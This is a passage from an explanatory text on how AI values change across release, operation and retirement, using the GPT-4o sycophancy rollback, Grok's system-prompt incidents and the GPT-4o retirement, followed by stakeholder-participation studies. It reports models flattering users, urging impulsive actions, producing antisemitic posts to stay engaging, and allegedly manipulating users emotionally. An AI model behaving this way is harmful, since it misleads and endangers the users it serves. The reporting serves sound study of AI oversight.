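A provider that fine-tunes a model to treat applicants equally should therefore test it on tasks unlike the training examples. If the examples are all conversations about fair hiring, but the employer lets the model sort the applicant database by itself, the training has the same gap as Claude 4's.

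## Values in release, operation and retirement

Changing what a trained model has learned means training it again, but much of the system's behaviour can still be changed without retraining. The provider can hold back a release or rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The employer can lower the recruitment tool's cut-off in an afternoon, and a rejected applicant can complain.

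| Entry point | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release threshold | The provider, or a deployer deciding whether to accept a new version | At the next release | The result, if the provider publishes it |
| System prompt | The provider, and deployers in their own products | Within minutes or hours | Nothing, unless the provider publishes the text or a user extracts it |
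| Retrieved sources (material the running system looks up) | Whoever selects the sources, and anyone who writes in them | As soon as the content changes | The sources, if the system cites them |
| Deployer settings | The deployer's managers and administrators | At once | Usually nothing |
| User ratings | Direct users | After further training, often weeks later | Their own rating, but not how much it counts |
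| Complaints | Anyone who knows that a system was involved | Anywhere from hours to years | The reply, and sometimes a press report or court record |
| Monitoring | Provider and deployer, or auditors who can get the data | As fast as outcomes become known | Published figures |
| Withdrawal | The provider for everyone, the deployer in its own work | Hours in an emergency, months with notice | The date, and whatever reasons the provider gives |

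Recruiters can rate the tool's rankings, so their feedback may influence its next version. Applicants never see the rankings, so they can give feedback only by complaining.

### Release thresholds

A release threshold is a requirement that a system must meet before it can launch. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger et al., 2026) describes how to set such thresholds, drawing on workshops and interviews with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes. A team begins with a "value hypothesis", which states the outcomes the team wants, the early measurements that could stand in for them, and the legal, ethical and safety limits that must hold. At each step from proof of concept to minimal product to full rollout, the project must meet a threshold set in advance.

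Jönsson and colleagues call these thresholds provisional, because a team can confirm the value only once people use the system in their work. For the recruitment tool, the employer might start with one office and continue only if recruiters there read the reasons behind the scores. But a threshold can stop only the problems that somebody thought to measure, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

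OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, went wrong. OpenAI had already released five major updates since launching the model in May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them and evaluated the result.

The training included reinforcement learning, in which several *reward signals* score the model's answers. OpenAI wants these signals to reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and introduced fresher data.

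OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping *sycophancy* in check. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to quit a job on impulse, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal $s$ scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' approval $u$ is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If $\lambda$ is the weight on approval, the total reward is

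$$r = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,u$$

The candid answer gets $0.8 - 0.3\lambda$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3\lambda$, so training favours flattery once $\lambda$ exceeds one third. If three separate changes each add 0.15 to $\lambda$, it takes all three to reverse the ranking, so testing each change alone would not reveal the reversal.

OpenAI then ran automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to questions about topics such as suicide or health. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new model in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions by giving them to different groups, and they seemed to like it.

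A few of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new OpenAI model reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about the change in tone than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it, and research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

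The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them into impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it had expected the changes to be subtle. Its release notes also contained little detail about what was new.

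### Whose values the signals carried

Every signal in this process reflected somebody's values, but the people with a stake in ChatGPT's answers include many who never press a button.

| Signal | Whose values it carried | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | Users who rated an answer, at the moment they read it | How the answer served them later, and its effects on other people |
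| A/B test | A small group of users, through their ratings, comparisons and habits of use | Harm that feels like satisfaction, or that is too rare for a small test |
| Automated tests | OpenAI's idea of a useful answer | Flattery |
| Safety tests | People whom a malicious user might hurt, and users with high-stakes questions | An ordinary user whom the model encourages in a bad decision |
| Expert testers | The Model Spec as experienced designers understood it, and their own taste | The views of anyone outside the company |

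The A/B test could miss rare but serious harm, though it may look like the most democratic of these because it let users choose. Suppose the new model pushes one user in 5,000 into serious trouble. A test with 10,000 people would include about two such cases, and both users may well have given the model a thumbs-up. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. At the same rate, 100,000 of them would get into serious trouble. OpenAI also blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement, but even users who are satisfied in the long term may be making life worse for other people.

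The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers' judgement. OpenAI largely agreed. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. These volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may be poorly suited to noticing sycophancy.

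Giving testers more power can let a handful of employees with similar tastes block something the public would like. In this case, though, a written standard supported the testers. The mistake was that nobody had turned the standard into a test, so the testers had only a feeling as evidence.

### Changing a system's instructions

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair worked within hours because it changed the system prompt, which is ordinary text that the model reads before the user's message. A new instruction there affects the next answer without any training. The chatbot Grok, which the company xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X, shows what can happen when controls on the system prompt are weak.

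In February 2025, a change to Grok's prompt kept it from using sources that claimed Musk spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change, and that it went unnoticed in the review before a larger update (The Decoder, 2025). In effect, one person had briefly changed which sources Grok could use on a political subject.

It happened again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI concluded the change violated its policies and "core values", and reversed it. The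 person, whom xAI didn't name, had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

xAI promised further checks, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a plan for a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts, so that the public could comment on every change. Readers could now see, for example, an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which Newsday quoted. In early July, they noticed a new one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the prompt now told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Users could object to the wording itself, instead of guessing at it from Grok's answers.

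Publication fell far short that same week. According to xAI's account, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to related software brought a set of old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. For 16 hours, Grok produced antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler. Engineers investigated by *ablation*, removing parts of the system one at a time to see what changed, and blamed three instructions: to speak plainly without fear of offending the "politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging.

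None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, but in an extremist thread, matching the tone meant producing more extremism. xAI found that in such cases Grok had overridden its "core values" in order to be engaging, and had put following earlier posts ahead of refusing an unsavoury request. Anyone who posted in a thread could therefore influence the answer. The posts Grok read were a kind of retrieved source, which made them an entry point for the values of the public, including values nobody at xAI intended to serve.

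In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company was updating by hand. Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live, which would make the record complete. The public would still have no say before a change takes effect, and in May and July the damage was done in less than a day.

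xAI's accounts are also the only evidence for what happened inside the company. They do establish how quickly somebody can change the values that a system realises while the trained model stays the same. A release test on the model would not have caught any of these changes, so the prompt needs a test of its own each time somebody edits it.

### Settings that deployers and users control

Deployers have their own controls. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that organisations with a ChatGPT workspace can switch on certain older models for a limited time while they adapt to a new one. An employer could use that time to check how the new model treats applicants before relying on it. The employer also sets the recruitment tool's cut-off and decides whether recruiters must open the explanation of a score and whether applicants can request a human review. It can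 change all three without the provider's help or the applicants' knowledge.

Users can give ChatGPT standing instructions, and OpenAI has added choices of tone. It regards these options partly as a response to disagreement about values, since one default can't suit 500 million people. But ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, confirmed in September 2025 that the service could override a user's choice of model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI presented this as a safety measure. It may be one for someone in a crisis, but users who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner found that they were sometimes talking to a different model.

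The applicant is worse off here than the ChatGPT user. Settings can satisfy people who want different things from the same tool if each person controls their own copy. When an employer sets the cut-off, the same setting applies to all four hundred applicants, and none of them chose it.

### What monitoring has to measure

Much of the monitoring meant to reveal a system's realised values can't do so. Jönsson and colleagues cite a review by Naveed and others, which found that most monitoring covers technical measures, such as response time, accuracy and drift, and neglects fairness, privacy and effects on the organisation. A recruitment tool can be fast, accurate on its test data and free from drift while the employer rejects hundreds of people without reading their applications.

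To detect that, someone has to record what people do with the output. If individual attention was an intended value, the employer needs to know how often recruiters open the explanation, how long they take to decide after opening it, and how often they disagree with the score. For equal treatment, the employer needs rates for each group at the interview and job-offer stages as well as at shortlisting. Jönsson and colleagues advise designing these measurements before building the system, because an unplanned log usually doesn't exist when someone needs it.

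Even a careful employer will miss some of the harm, because it learns how well the people it hired performed but not how well the people it turned away would have. One remedy is to interview a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants. Suppose a recruiter reads the top 30 of 400 applications, and the employer also interviews 20 of the other 370. If three of those 20 are suitable, the tool is missing an estimated 55 or so suitable people per vacancy. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 12 to 140. Even if the low figure were right, the employer would have learned something that its accuracy reports had not shown, and repeating the exercise for each vacancy would narrow the range.

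Choosing the wrong measure can hide a real loss. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that its successors were cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) measured the models' behaviour by clinical standards and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. On that finding, a company that tracked only empathy scores would have seen no problem. But users may have lost something else they valued, such as a familiar way of working, and mistaken the cause of their disappointment.

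Monitoring also works only if someone is ready to act on it. For each measure, the employer could name a person who will read it, a level that triggers a response, and the response itself, such as raising the cut-off for human review or restoring the previous version. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognise the April problem, even though millions of people were using the model and many were posting about it. Applicants rarely compare rejections with one another, so a biased recruitment tool could run for much longer before anyone saw a pattern.

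### How a complaint reaches a decision

Suppose an applicant returning to work after a long illness suspects they were marked down for the gap in their work history. For a complaint to change anything, they first have to know that software scored their application. They then have to complain to the employer, because they have no contract with the tool's provider and may not know its name.

The employer may find several possible causes. The model may have lowered the score because of the gap, the cut-off may have been too high, or other applicants may have been better qualified. To tell these apart, the employer needs a record of the score, the model version, the system prompt and the settings on that day. The employer can change the cut-off itself, but only the provider can change what the model learned to score highly. If the bias comes from the base model, the complaint has to be passed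 on to another company. It may never get there, and if it does, it will probably be only a line in a spreadsheet.

At each step, someone can reasonably close the case. A customer-service employee may apologise and arrange an interview, which helps this applicant but doesn't change how the system scores the next one. One complaint is also weak evidence of a pattern, so someone must be able to compare it with similar complaints made to other employers. The Value Register that IEEE 7000 calls for would help. If staff filed each complaint under the requirement it concerns, the provider could see that eleven employers had received complaints about career gaps, and could trace them to the decision to predict who "stayed at least three years".

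Complaints about GPT-4o met few of these obstacles. Users knew which product had changed and when. They complained in public and all at once, many of them were paying customers, and OpenAI could satisfy them by restoring the old model. These conditions make a complaint more likely to succeed, but they have little to do with how serious the harm is.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in several steps, and press reports sometimes run them together.

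| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it in ChatGPT; after protests, OpenAI restores it for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removes the "latest" ChatGPT version from its API, the service through which developers use its models |
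| 3 April 2026 | Business, enterprise and education customers lose it in their custom chatbots |
| 23 October 2026 | Planned shutdown of the first API version |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the last two general text versions in the API |

OpenAI quickly reversed its removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) reports that the reversal took less than 24 hours. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave way quickly and the model returned a few days later. This was the only clear victory for the campaign, known as Keep4o.

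The campaigners' reasons for valuing GPT-4o are fairly well documented. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the campaign's hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026, and had a language model sort them, with up to two reasons per post. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had a companion called Rui who, for that user, existed only in GPT-4o. Others had practical needs, such as the autistic users mentioned by QbitAI, who relied on the model to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

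Surprisingly, the campaigners asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility slightly more often than they asked for access to the model (46% versus 42% of the posts that made a demand). They asked for compensation in about 1% of these posts. Wu concludes that a newer version may succeed an older one technically without replacing it for the people who used it.

These figures describe the campaign, not ChatGPT's users in general. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had no reason to use the hashtag. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and so far Wu has checked its sorting against a human's only for the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

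The same warmth had harmed other people. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits filed together in November alleged that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users over long conversations. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), reports eight lawsuits linking the model's affirming answers to suicides and mental health crises. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign was evidence of the danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

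That argument weakens the inference from "users want this" to "this is good for them", particularly for a model that OpenAI had trained partly on users' approval. It doesn't justify ignoring everyone who was attached to the model. People also grow attached to good doctors, and losing a writing aid that works is still a loss, however it came to suit its user. The families' objections also deserved a hearing, because some of the users most badly affected could no longer post.

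In its January notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. It said their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI would retire GPT-4o because those improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and would concentrate on the models most people used. The notice doesn't mention the lawsuits, although the OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, presents the retirement as a response to them.

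The 0.1% figure is less meaningful than it seems. As one petition pointed out, ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 automatically, so they had to go back to GPT-4o by hand, and free users couldn't choose it at all. The figure measures how many people overrode a default, but it doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them. And 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had in April 2025 would have been half a million people. Still, a company can't run every old model forever, and somebody has to decide how few users are too few. OpenAI could have consulted people about that threshold before it knew which model would fall below it.

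Users had 15 days' notice. The main petition passed 20,000 signatures, and on 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with hundreds of paper cranes. By then, many had begun to ask for less. A petition in early February asked OpenAI to release the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that others could study and preserve it. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group repeated the request and asked OpenAI, if it refused, to at least promise not to delete the weights. When 量子位 reported on the campaign in October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures and OpenAI had not responded.

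Developers fared somewhat better than ChatGPT users. OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the models would remain in the API. But as Wu points out, the newest fixed version in the API dates from November 2024, and OpenAI never issued one matching the later model that ChatGPT users had known. That later model left the API in February, three months after the notice recorded in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining general text versions the following January. Its stated policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less, but GPT-4o got three months. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, but this is unlikely to help the person who misses Rui.

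Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it left the model available to paying users. Keeping a model's weights allows a developer to restore access later, which deletion would make impossible, though storage alone does not give anyone access.

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard Voice Mode, another familiar part of ChatGPT, on 11 December, which gave customers 31 days to object. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks the company to keep the mode alongside the new version, partly because some customers depend on it for accessibility.

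## When stakeholders are consulted in practice

The people who petitioned OpenAI over GPT-4o were objecting to a decision the company had already made. Guidance on responsible AI mostly asks companies to consult such people much earlier. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines whether companies do this by comparing 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 people who build AI systems and interviews with ten of them.

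### What the guidance asks for

The documents came from 29 organisations, among them UN agencies, government bodies and campaign groups such as Amnesty International. Kallina and colleagues excluded companies' own guidance, because they wanted an outside standard to compare companies with. They found five reasons for involving stakeholders:

- to give affected people more power over decisions (26 of the 29 organisations)
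- to understand the setting in which people will use the system (26)
- to anticipate risks (22)
- to increase public understanding and trust (16)
- to let the public scrutinise and monitor the system (15)

These reasons require involvement at different times. People can have power over a system's purpose only if they are consulted before it is settled, so the Montreal Declaration calls for citizens to deliberate on the objectives of AI systems. Monitoring can begin only once a system is running, and the European Commission's expert group recommends collecting feedback regularly after deployment. Together, the documents call for involvement from the first plan onwards. Kallina and colleagues think the documents should state this more explicitly, since practitioners in earlier studies found such guidance too abstract to apply.

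### What practitioners reported

Kallina and colleagues asked each respondent about one system they had worked on, to get accounts of experience instead of opinions about good practice. The most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%) and to make the system more usable (48%). Only 11% involved them to give affected people some control.

Respondents also listed whom they expected their system to affect and whom they had involved. While 28% expected an effect on the general public, only 4% had involved the public. For affected non-users, such as job applicants, the figures were 32% and 11%. The percentages in the paper's appendix also make it possible to work out how many respondents involved the groups they themselves expected to affect:

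| Group | Expected to affect it | Of these, involved it | All who involved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 97 (75%) | 60 | 75 (58%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 (32%) | 6 | 14 (11%) |
| General public | 37 (28%) | 3 | 5 (4%) |

Only one in seven respondents who expected their system to affect non-users had involved any of them. Of the 14 respondents who reported involving affected non-users, eight had not listed non-users among the people affected. Some of these eight may have consulted non-users and concluded that the system wouldn't affect them, but others probably misread a question.

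Kallina and colleagues also tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group they expected to affect. They found no significant difference and concluded that involvement did not depend on impact. That conclusion is too strong, because for the general public the test compares three respondents out of 37 with two out of 93, and with numbers this small it could have missed quite a large difference. The low rates of involvement are better evidence of neglect.

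Respondents most often used prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), and only 5% used any method that involved the public. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late, when there was something to show. None had worked out a system's objective with its users or affected non-users. Nearly all had received the objective from their own management or a client's, and only three had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing. A provider working this way might ask applicants to test its online form but never whether "stayed at least three years" is a fair definition of a good hire.

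The interviewees' explanations were mostly about incentives. Eight said stakeholders' input could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found managers interested only in bad press that might "affect our numbers". The same person described pressure to "get the answers that we want".

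Regulation may change this, but the survey is inconclusive. In regulated industries, 17% of respondents involved affected non-users, compared with 5% elsewhere. However, Kallina and colleagues compared 15 groups, which makes some differences likely by chance, and the difference for affected non-users was not significant after they corrected for this. Regulation does seem to bring in legal and compliance teams. In regulated industries, 59% of respondents involved them, compared with 29% elsewhere, and this difference was still significant after the correction.

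The sample has weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a platform of paid research participants that had no filter for AI practitioners, so they relied on screening questions. They found the rest through their own online networks. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and 78% had worked on AI for three years or less. Six of the ten interviewees lived in the United Kingdom. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it. Kallina and colleagues suggest that less interested practitioners might involve stakeholders even less, which is plausible but untested. The survey is decent evidence of a pattern, but its 4% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

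### Research projects and a newer count

Academic researchers have less reason to protect a product, yet earlier reviews found a similar pattern in their work. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers whose researchers said they had used participatory methods. All 80 projects let stakeholders influence the user interface. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them contribute to technical choices such as the model type, objective or decision threshold. Three involved community members throughout.

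Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values through methods such as interviews and surveys, 57 consulted them only once. In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leads chose who took part. None of the projects let stakeholders reject AI altogether, partly because the review selected papers about AI systems, and a team that participants had talked out of using AI would have had no system to write about.

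Kallina and colleagues cite another review, by Corbett and others, which placed academic projects on Arnstein's ladder and found that participants seldom had much authority. Sherry Arnstein devised the ladder in 1969 to show how much power citizens had in public planning. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes its eight rungs, which run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, with informing, consultation and placation in between as forms of tokenism. According to Ajmani and colleagues, researchers in some of the reviewed projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

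The main earlier study of companies is *Going public* (2023), which covers commercial AI labs. Kallina and colleagues report that the study's interviewees knew what good public participation looked like but rarely saw any in their workplaces, even though the researchers had chosen people who favoured participation.

*Participatory AI* (2025) describes case studies in which users had real influence over identifying problems and designing interfaces, but researchers usually made the technical choices. In a manufacturing project, the researchers alone chose the AI methods, and in an agricultural one, farmers had no part in generating the artificial training data. Students had more influence in an education project, where their annotations directly shaped how the model specialised. Stakeholders may find it easier to influence a model by labelling data than by choosing its architecture.

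Mushkani's atlas of 131 participatory projects records participation more often in problem formulation than at any other stage, which seems to contradict the older findings.

| Decision | Commercial teams (Kallina and colleagues) | Research projects (Delgado and colleagues) | Participatory projects (Mushkani) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem | No interviewee set objectives jointly | 8 of 80 | 85 of 131 |
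| Model and training | – | 8 of 80 | 9 of 131 for model development, 16 for training |
| Interface and testing | 42% tested prototypes, 41% usability | All 80, for the interface | 57 of 131, for evaluation |
| Deployment and oversight | – | – | 33 of 131 for deployment, 72 for governance |

Most of the disagreement comes from how the atlas selected its projects. It includes only projects where stakeholders or frontline staff had documented influence. Most are in public, civic and humanitarian work, and universities and non-profits lead many of them. The atlas is therefore good evidence that affected people can help define a problem, but 85 out of 131 is not an estimate of how often they get to do so. The sources agree, however, that outsiders rarely influence the model itself, even in projects chosen for stakeholder participation.

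### The stages that governance documents cover

Laws and official guidance could push companies to consult stakeholders earlier, but they may also concentrate on the later stages. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify more than 1,000 governance documents and found that mentions of risk cluster around deployment and operation. It calls this a "post-hoc framing" and recommends more attention to data collection. The finding bears on consultation only indirectly, because the initiative counted mentions of risks, not of stakeholders. Still, a rule that first applies at deployment gives a provider little reason to ask anyone about old hiring records.

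The classification is also rough. The researchers chose the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that maintains the document archive. Six documents is very few for choosing a model that will sort a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that it hasn't finished a systematic validation. The initiative also warns in its *AI Governance Map* that the model tends to find coverage where a document merely uses governance-related language.

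The newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, which summarises the project's April 2026 report in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, describes two further errors by the model. The model has trouble distinguishing neighbouring stages, such as deployment and monitoring, and it applies stages too freely. Confusing deployment with monitoring hardly affects the main finding, since both come late. Applying stages too freely could matter more, for example if the model counted a document as covering deployment whenever the word appeared.

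The choice of documents may matter more than any of these errors. Most come from the US federal government, and the archive generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. Discrimination law, for example, already limits what an employer may do with biased hiring records, so data collection may look less regulated than it is. Partly because of such omissions, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who used the same classifications for 684 federal documents in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, caution that low coverage does not mean weak regulation.

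### Whether earlier is always better

Companies that consult people too late could consult them earlier, but people asked at the start have to judge a system that doesn't exist yet. David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980 as a dilemma about controlling technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes the first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains that change also becomes harder because people get used to a technology and build social practices around it.

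A simple calculation shows when the dilemma matters. Let $p$ be the chance that a consultation reveals a problem. Let $H$ be the harm the problem would do if nobody fixed it, and $c$ the cost of fixing it at that point, including any harm already done. The expected benefit of consulting is

$$b = p\,(H - c)$$

With invented figures and $H = 100$, two problems with the recruitment tool give opposite answers:

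| Problem | At planning | At the prototype | After six months of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model marks down career breaks | 0.80 × (100 − 5) = 76 | 0.85 × (100 − 30) = 59.5 | 0.90 × (100 − 80) = 18 |
| Recruiters stop reading the explanations | 0.10 × (100 − 5) = 9.5 | 0.20 × (100 − 5) = 19 | 0.90 × (100 − 20) = 72 |

Applicants returning from parental leave could predict the first problem before coding began, and fixing it later means retraining the model. Hardly anyone would predict the second, because recruiters do read the explanations in a trial, but the employer can fix it easily by changing how recruiters work. Earlier consultation is better for problems that people can foresee and that are hard to reverse, but not for those that emerge only in use and are easy to fix.

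The hardest problems are both unforeseeable and hard to reverse. Users' attachment to GPT-4o may be an example. Few people could have told OpenAI in May 2024 that some users would come to depend on the model's manner, and by August 2025 removing the model hurt them. Asking more people at the start would probably not have helped much. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a common response, which is to keep the technology flexible so that people can correct it later. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) adds rules that adapt quickly and serious attempts to predict how people will live with a technology. For a single project, Burr and Leslie recommend leaving time in the schedule to return to earlier steps.

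There are still two reasons to consult stakeholders early. First, people whom developers haven't asked already have some of the knowledge that developers lack. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* points out that Collingridge's dilemma identifies a problem of timing but doesn't explain why the knowledge is missing. Second, according to *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009), most proposals for dealing with the dilemma would involve more people before anyone makes irreversible commitments.

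Choosing a purpose also involves more than prediction. Applicants can say whether they accept being scored by software without knowing how well it will work. They may change their minds later, which is a reason to ask them again, but a provider that waits for better evidence before consulting them will have already chosen the purpose without them.

The prototype tests that Kallina and colleagues found usually come after management has set the objective and before anyone can see how people behave when the system is part of their work. They are good for finding a confusing screen. They could also reveal the first problem in the table, though by then it is harder to fix, and they would probably miss the second.

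### Costs, and consultation without influence

There is some evidence that participation improves systems. Mushkani and colleagues, who propose a lifecycle that citizens and experts run jointly, cite projects in logistics and medicine where involving frontline users improved performance or exposed risks that developers might have missed. Ajmani and colleagues cite a study in which parents helped researchers understand the likely failings of a child-welfare algorithm. These are individual cases, and successful ones are more likely to be published.

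Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind the papers in their review, and most of the difficulties they described concerned time, money and management. Company staff had to fit participation to targets set from above. Academics had to publish quickly and find new funding, and if the funding ran out, the community was left with an unfinished project. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of people's time. Another regretted starting with whoever was easy to contact, because this left out the people the project was supposed to benefit.

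Consultation also takes up participants' time. One interviewee remarked that someone who helped with every design decision would have no time for anything else. Some teams therefore use stand-ins. In one project, selected participants trained models to make decisions on their behalf, because nobody could vote a hundred times a day on where resources should go. This saves time, but participants can no longer object to a particular decision unless someone shows it to them.

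Meaningful participation is harder to achieve as the number of people involved grows. Ajmani and colleagues argue that people must first be informed, then consent, and then have some power over the outcome. A team can explain a recruitment tool to twelve applicants in an afternoon, but not to everyone whose CV is in the training data.

An easier alternative is to consult people without letting them influence anything. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit". The paper presents the current enthusiasm for participation in AI as repeating an old cycle, and warns that such cycles have often ended in disenchantment and exploitation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when nobody has an enforceable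 right to influence the result.

The interviewee with the two-hour sessions thought they were still better than nothing. They often are, since even a short session can reveal a mistake that the team is glad to correct. But a session is no better than nothing when a company uses it to answer later critics, or when people who might have organised a protest attend workshops instead. Participants can't easily tell beforehand which kind of consultation they have joined. A provider could help by telling them at the start which decisions are still open, and afterwards what changed because of their input.

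*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) would require a similar record, counting a contribution as participation only if someone can link it to a change in the system or its governance. This would rule out consultations with no traceable effect, but it wouldn't guarantee participants much power. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec would qualify because it led to changes in the text, even though the company decided which changes to make.

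Suppose a provider can afford to convene a panel of applicants only three times. One meeting should come before it chooses the outcome to predict, while the panel can still say that the tool shouldn't exist. The provider would do better to save at least one of the other two until employers have used the tool for several months, though it would probably want to use both on the prototype, where comments are specific and easy to act on. It should set aside money for the later meeting at the start, because the project's budget will usually have run out by then.

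## What updates and redeployment do to earlier value choices

By the time an applicants' panel meets again, the recruitment tool may differ from the one it discussed. The provider may have retrained the model or moved it to a newer base model, and the employer may have started using it for other jobs. Usually, engineers gather new data, train the model and test it, while everyone assumes that the earlier decisions about what to predict, whom to compare and how large a gap to accept still stand. Lifecycle diagrams can obscure this, because the arrow from monitoring back to an earlier stage suggests that the team makes those decisions again.

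### Changes that bypass an earlier decision

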